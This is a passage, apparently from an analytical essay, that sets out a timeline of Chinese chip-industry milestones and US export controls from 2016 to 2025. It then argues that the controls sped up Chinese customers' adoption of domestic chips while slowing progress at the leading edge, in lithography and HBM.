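| 2016 | Founding of YMTC and CXMT | |
| 2018 | Huawei announces its first Ascend processors | Denial order against ZTE |
| 2019 | Second Big Fund | Huawei joins the Entity List; pressure on the Dutch over EUV |
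| 2020 | | Foreign-made chips for Huawei need a licence; SMIC joins the Entity List |
| 2021 | SMIC ships its first 7-nanometre chips | |
| 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and advanced factories |
| 2024 | Third Big Fund | Control on HBM |
| 2025 | Quotas for domestic chips and tools | H20 needs a licence |

China was trying to make its own lithography machines 20 years before the October 2022 rules, and it founded its two main memory companies before the United States had cut off any large Chinese technology company. Even SMIC's 7-nanometre process predated the October 2022 rules. The controls can't have caused programmes that already existed, and China seems unlikely to have abandoned them if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

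The timing of events after 2018 fits the critics' argument better. The second Big Fund was set up five months after Huawei was listed, although officials must have been planning it for longer. The clearest change is among customers. Huawei had been offering its Ascend chips since 2018, but Nvidia still dominated the market in 2022. Chinese internet companies began to buy domestic chips in large numbers only when they could no longer count on getting American ones. Their engineers now find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, and Epoch AI thinks this could make the software improve faster than the chips. Chinese toolmakers have gained in a similar way.

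There is also good evidence of a slowdown where money and demand can't make up for missing equipment. SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2021 without EUV, but five years later its best process was still closer to that generation than to TSMC's newest, despite enormous state support. Progress in HBM has also been slow. CXMT has cash and more orders than it can fill, but it started late on a difficult product and can't freely buy the equipment it needs.

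Both sides are partly right, because the controls seem to have sped up the adoption of Chinese products but slowed their improvement at the leading edge. The slowdown matters more for China's current computing power, because Chinese factories can't yet fill the orders that the controls have shifted to them.

That could change, because the lack of EUV machines limits SMIC immediately, while Huawei's gains from loyal customers and better software build up over years. Cunningham already describes China as close to "practical self-sufficiency", though this requires many extra chips and much more time and electricity. If CXMT's HBM arrives on schedule and the Shenzhen laboratory gets its EUV machine to work around 2030, the United States will have much less to withhold, and Huawei will have customers who learned to manage without Nvidia.
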